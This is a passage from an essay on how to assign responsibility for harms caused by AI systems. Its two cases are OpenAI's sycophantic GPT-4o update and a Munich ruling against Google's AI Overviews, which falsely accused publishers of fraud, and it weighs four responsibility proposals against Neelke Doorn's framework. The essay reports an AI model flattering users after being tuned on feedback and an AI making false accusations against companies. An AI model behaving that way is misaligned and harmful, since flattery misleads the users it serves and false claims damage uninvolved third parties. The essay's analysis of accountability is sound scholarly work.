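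Even a perfect calculation would assign part of the responsibility to the people who clicked "thumbs up", though they were telling OpenAI that they liked an answer and could not know how the company would weigh their clicks. OpenAI accepts that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

In the Munich case, a causal calculation would produce an even stranger result. The judges thought that one of the accusations, about unexpected invoices after phone calls, clearly came from the law firm's article. The law firm would therefore share responsibility for accusing a publisher it had never mentioned. So would the person who searched for "scam", although Google's own software had suggested the word. The court avoided these results by asking only whether Google had caused the harm, not how much it had contributed, much as Thompson treats causation as a threshold.

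Causal shares are more useful to engineers repairing a model. If OpenAI had known that feedback and memory were harmful only together, it could have kept one of them. It could protect users without knowing this, because restoring the old version removed every change at once.

### A missing test and an ignored complaint

Dividing responsibility by role gives a more plausible verdict on the GPT-4o update. OpenAI both developed the model and ran ChatGPT, so it had no other firm to blame. The expert testers' job was to report their impressions, and some reported that the model felt wrong. Users had no duty to give feedback that would train an honest model.

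Whoever approved the release made a mistake, but perhaps an understandable one, since the doubts were vague and the numbers were good. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had published rules telling its models not to flatter people and its staff had discussed the risk. The person responsible for the release process should have made sure that somebody tested for it. If nobody had that job, whoever divided up the work is at fault, as with the heater bot that nobody had tested with the shop's brochures.

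The Munich judges came close to the role proposal when they held Google liable because it offers the overviews and controls the AI. They noted that Google is a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, but this helped the publishers very little, because the Act would at most have let them complain to a regulator. The judges relied on older German law instead. In effect, that law made Google responsible for a result rather than for taking reasonable precautions, so the ruling identifies a firm that has to stop the harm but not a person who did a job badly.

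We can still look for a failed duty in the facts. The judges considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after someone complained about it, and noted that the publishers had complained. From February onwards, someone at Google should have compared the overview with its sources. If the staff who handled complaints had no time or instructions to do this, their managers are more to blame than they are.

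Vetrugno applies this argument to the board of directors. He thinks directors don't have to understand every answer an AI system produces, but they do have to set up an organisation that can control the system. This is a reasonable description of a director's role, but it doesn't remove the need to look for fault below the board, because a director who sets up a sound complaints process is not at fault when a manager ignores it.

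### The people who took part

OpenAI's "we" suggests that its staff were jointly responsible for the update. On Kutz's account, all the employees who knew that nobody had tested for sycophancy, and who helped release the model anyway, are accountable for the release. This could include an expert tester who expressed doubts and then went on working. Under the role proposal, that tester would be judged much more favourably, because the tester's job was to give a warning, not to decide about the release. The role proposal gives the better verdict here. OpenAI says it should have listened more closely to its testers, and it would be perverse to blame them along with the people who didn't listen.

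Neither proposal blames the users. They did not intend to take part in the release, and they did not knowingly contribute to a flattering model, so Lawson's principle does not apply to them either.

In the Munich case, joint responsibility adds almost nothing, because Google and the law firm had no common project and the court found only Google liable. Floridi's rule would hold the law firm responsible by default, along with everyone else in the network. The firm could escape responsibility by showing that it had written about a different company, but it would have to spend time defending itself against an unjustified accusation.

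Joint liability would have mattered more if a newspaper had put Google's AI on its own website and the AI had made the same accusations there. The publishers could then have asked both the newspaper and Google to stop, and each might have blamed the other. Under joint liability, the publishers could have taken legal action against either.

### A broad promise and a narrow order

Both cases led to duties for the future, but of very different kinds. OpenAI promised to examine the behaviour of all its models before release, which could protect every user from many kinds of deception, not just flattery. But the company wrote its own duties, named no one to carry them out, and gave outsiders no power to enforce them. Its promises also don't guarantee that overseers will be independent of the people who want to launch the product, as Thompson proposes.

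A court can enforce the Munich order with large fines, and Google can't satisfy it by showing that the text has changed. Google argued that its AI no longer produced the accusations, but the judges thought the accusations could reappear, since the overviews vary between searches and Google had not given a binding promise. However, the order covers only certain statements about two publishers. If the AI later confuses a bakery with a fraudulent company of a similar name, the bakery has to complain or go to court itself.

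The order leaves Google to decide how to comply. Google could block overviews for searches that mention the two publishers, which would be easy but would protect nobody else. Or it could build software that compares every overview with the linked pages and removes claims that none of them supports. The judges thought such a comparison was possible, but they did not require it in general. Someone who wanted to prevent further false accusations would combine a promise as broad as OpenAI's with a penalty like the Munich court's.

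### Doorn's three perspectives

The philosopher Neelke Doorn developed a way to compare such verdicts for engineering projects. In *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011), she describes three perspectives from which people ascribe responsibility, each with its own aim.

Under the merit-based perspective, people should be blamed only if they deserve it. Doorn gives five conditions for this: the person could act intentionally, acted freely, knew or could have known the consequences, contributed causally to them, and violated some norm. The rights-based perspective is meant to protect victims. Under it, people may not expose others to a risk without their informed consent, and anyone who causes harm has to make it good, even if they were not at fault. Under the consequentialist perspective, responsibility should go to whoever can best solve the problem.

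Doorn applied the three perspectives to a new sewage treatment method. Researchers had developed it in a three-litre laboratory reactor, and a team was scaling it up to a 1,500-litre pilot plant. The treated water might contain harmful substances that the law did not yet regulate. The future users of the technology thought the researchers should investigate this, while most of the researchers left it to a phase of the project they were not responsible for.

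Doorn imagines that the substances later harm farmers. She thinks that from the merit-based perspective, probably nobody would be responsible, because no individual would meet all five conditions. From the rights-based perspective, the water boards that used the method would have to pay, which might discourage them from trying new technology at all. The consequentialist perspective worked best. Ethicists studying the project pointed out that nobody had taken on the task of investigating the substances, and a consultancy and a university then applied for money to do it.

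This is one project, and the ethicists were there to raise the issue. Doorn's choice of standards also favours the winning perspective, since one of the two is whether a perspective helps to improve the technology. She recognises that the other standard, whether people would find the result fair, can count against that perspective.

Her pessimism about merit does not apply to the GPT-4o update. Whoever approved the release seems to have acted freely, helped to cause the harm, and gone against OpenAI's published rules. If they took part in the discussions about sycophancy, they also knew about the risk. One person could well meet all five conditions. Outsiders can't identify that person because OpenAI has not said who it was. Thompson's problem, by contrast, would remain even with a complete record.

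The Munich ruling fits the rights-based perspective, because the court protected the publishers without asking whether Google was at fault. Doorn criticises this perspective for concentrating on compensation, which gives engineers little reason to improve a design. But the Munich court awarded no compensation. It prohibited Google from repeating the accusations, and a firm that faces a fine for each violation has a direct reason to change its software. Doorn's requirement of consent is harder to meet in both cases. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the publishers were not using Google's AI when it generated the accusations against them.

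### The four proposals compared

The four proposals do not correspond neatly to Doorn's perspectives. Role duties can fit the merit-based perspective if they require care, and the rights-based one if they require a result. Joint responsibility is rights-based when it concerns compensation, while duties to prevent a repetition are mostly consequentialist. Causal share fits none of the perspectives well, because it measures only one of the five conditions for blame.

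The table rates how each proposal did in the two cases. The criteria of fairness, help for victims and prevention roughly match Doorn's three aims.

| Proposal | Fairness to those blamed | An addressee for the person deceived | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal share | Poor: users who clicked and a law firm that wrote about someone else get shares | Poor: outsiders can't run the experiments | Good for finding which change to undo |
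| Role | Good, if somebody had the duty and it was reasonable | Good: the firm that offers and controls the product | Good for known faults, but a task without an owner goes undone |
| Joint responsibility | Poor for blame, because it groups testers who gave warnings with those who ignored them | Very good when several firms are liable, but no gain when only one is | Fair: firms have a reason to check on each other, but employees gain little by objecting |
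| Duties to prevent a repetition | Good, if people can carry out the tasks they receive | Poor: a promise about the next model does not answer the last user | Very good, if someone can enforce them |

The second column needs a qualification for each case. The publishers in Munich found an addressee, but the false statements were about them. A reader who believed the overview and cancelled an order got nothing from the ruling. OpenAI's users received a public explanation, which is more than most people get from a company, but they could not question whoever made the decision.

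### Where the proposals conflict

Doorn considers the objection that her perspectives can't be rivals, because blame concerns the past and the duty to solve a problem concerns the future. She replies that blame and such duties depend on each other. In her example, an engineer knowingly designs a device with a fatal flaw, although a safe design was available, and somebody dies. People blame the engineer for neglecting a duty to take care, which concerned the future at the time. People also take such duties more seriously if they expect blame for neglecting them.

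OpenAI's promises could have the same effect. In April 2025, the person who approved the update could say that no test had found sycophancy. Once the release process includes a test for sycophancy, a manager who skips it can no longer use that excuse.

Some of the verdicts are also compatible because they answer different questions. The Munich court could order Google to stop without deciding whether any employee had been careless. Google could then use the role proposal to find out who should have dealt with the complaint, and its engineers could use causal experiments to find out why the AI had confused the companies.

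Other verdicts conflict with each other. If a victim sues one of two liable firms, the victim is entitled to a different sum under causal share than under joint liability, so a legal system has to choose between them. An investigator also has to choose between Kutz's verdict on the tester who expressed doubts but kept working and the more lenient verdict based on the tester's role.

Blame and prevention can conflict in practice even if they are compatible in theory. OpenAI's longer account was useful to other developers because it described the doubts and the decision to release anyway. If the company had expected the public to demand the decision-maker's name, it might have published only the shorter account. An internal investigation that keeps names private, as Thompson suggests, can reduce this conflict, but outsiders then have to trust that it happened.

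Prevention and fairness can conflict in a similar way. OpenAI might get very thorough testing for a while by holding one tester personally responsible for every release of a flattering model. Doorn doubts that such arrangements last, because people who think a task is unfair tend to do it less carefully. In her example, a group always makes the same person take the minutes of its meetings, and after a while the minutes may not be very good.

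Doorn suggests looking for a fair procedure instead of a perfectly fair division of tasks. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, she considers a procedure fair if everyone involved can accept it in light of their own moral views. OpenAI's testers and managers could agree before the next release on how many serious doubts would delay it. A manager who then ignored that limit would be breaking a rule they had accepted. The Munich publishers could not have made such an agreement with Google, because they had no part in building the overviews and no reason to expect that Google's AI would write about them.
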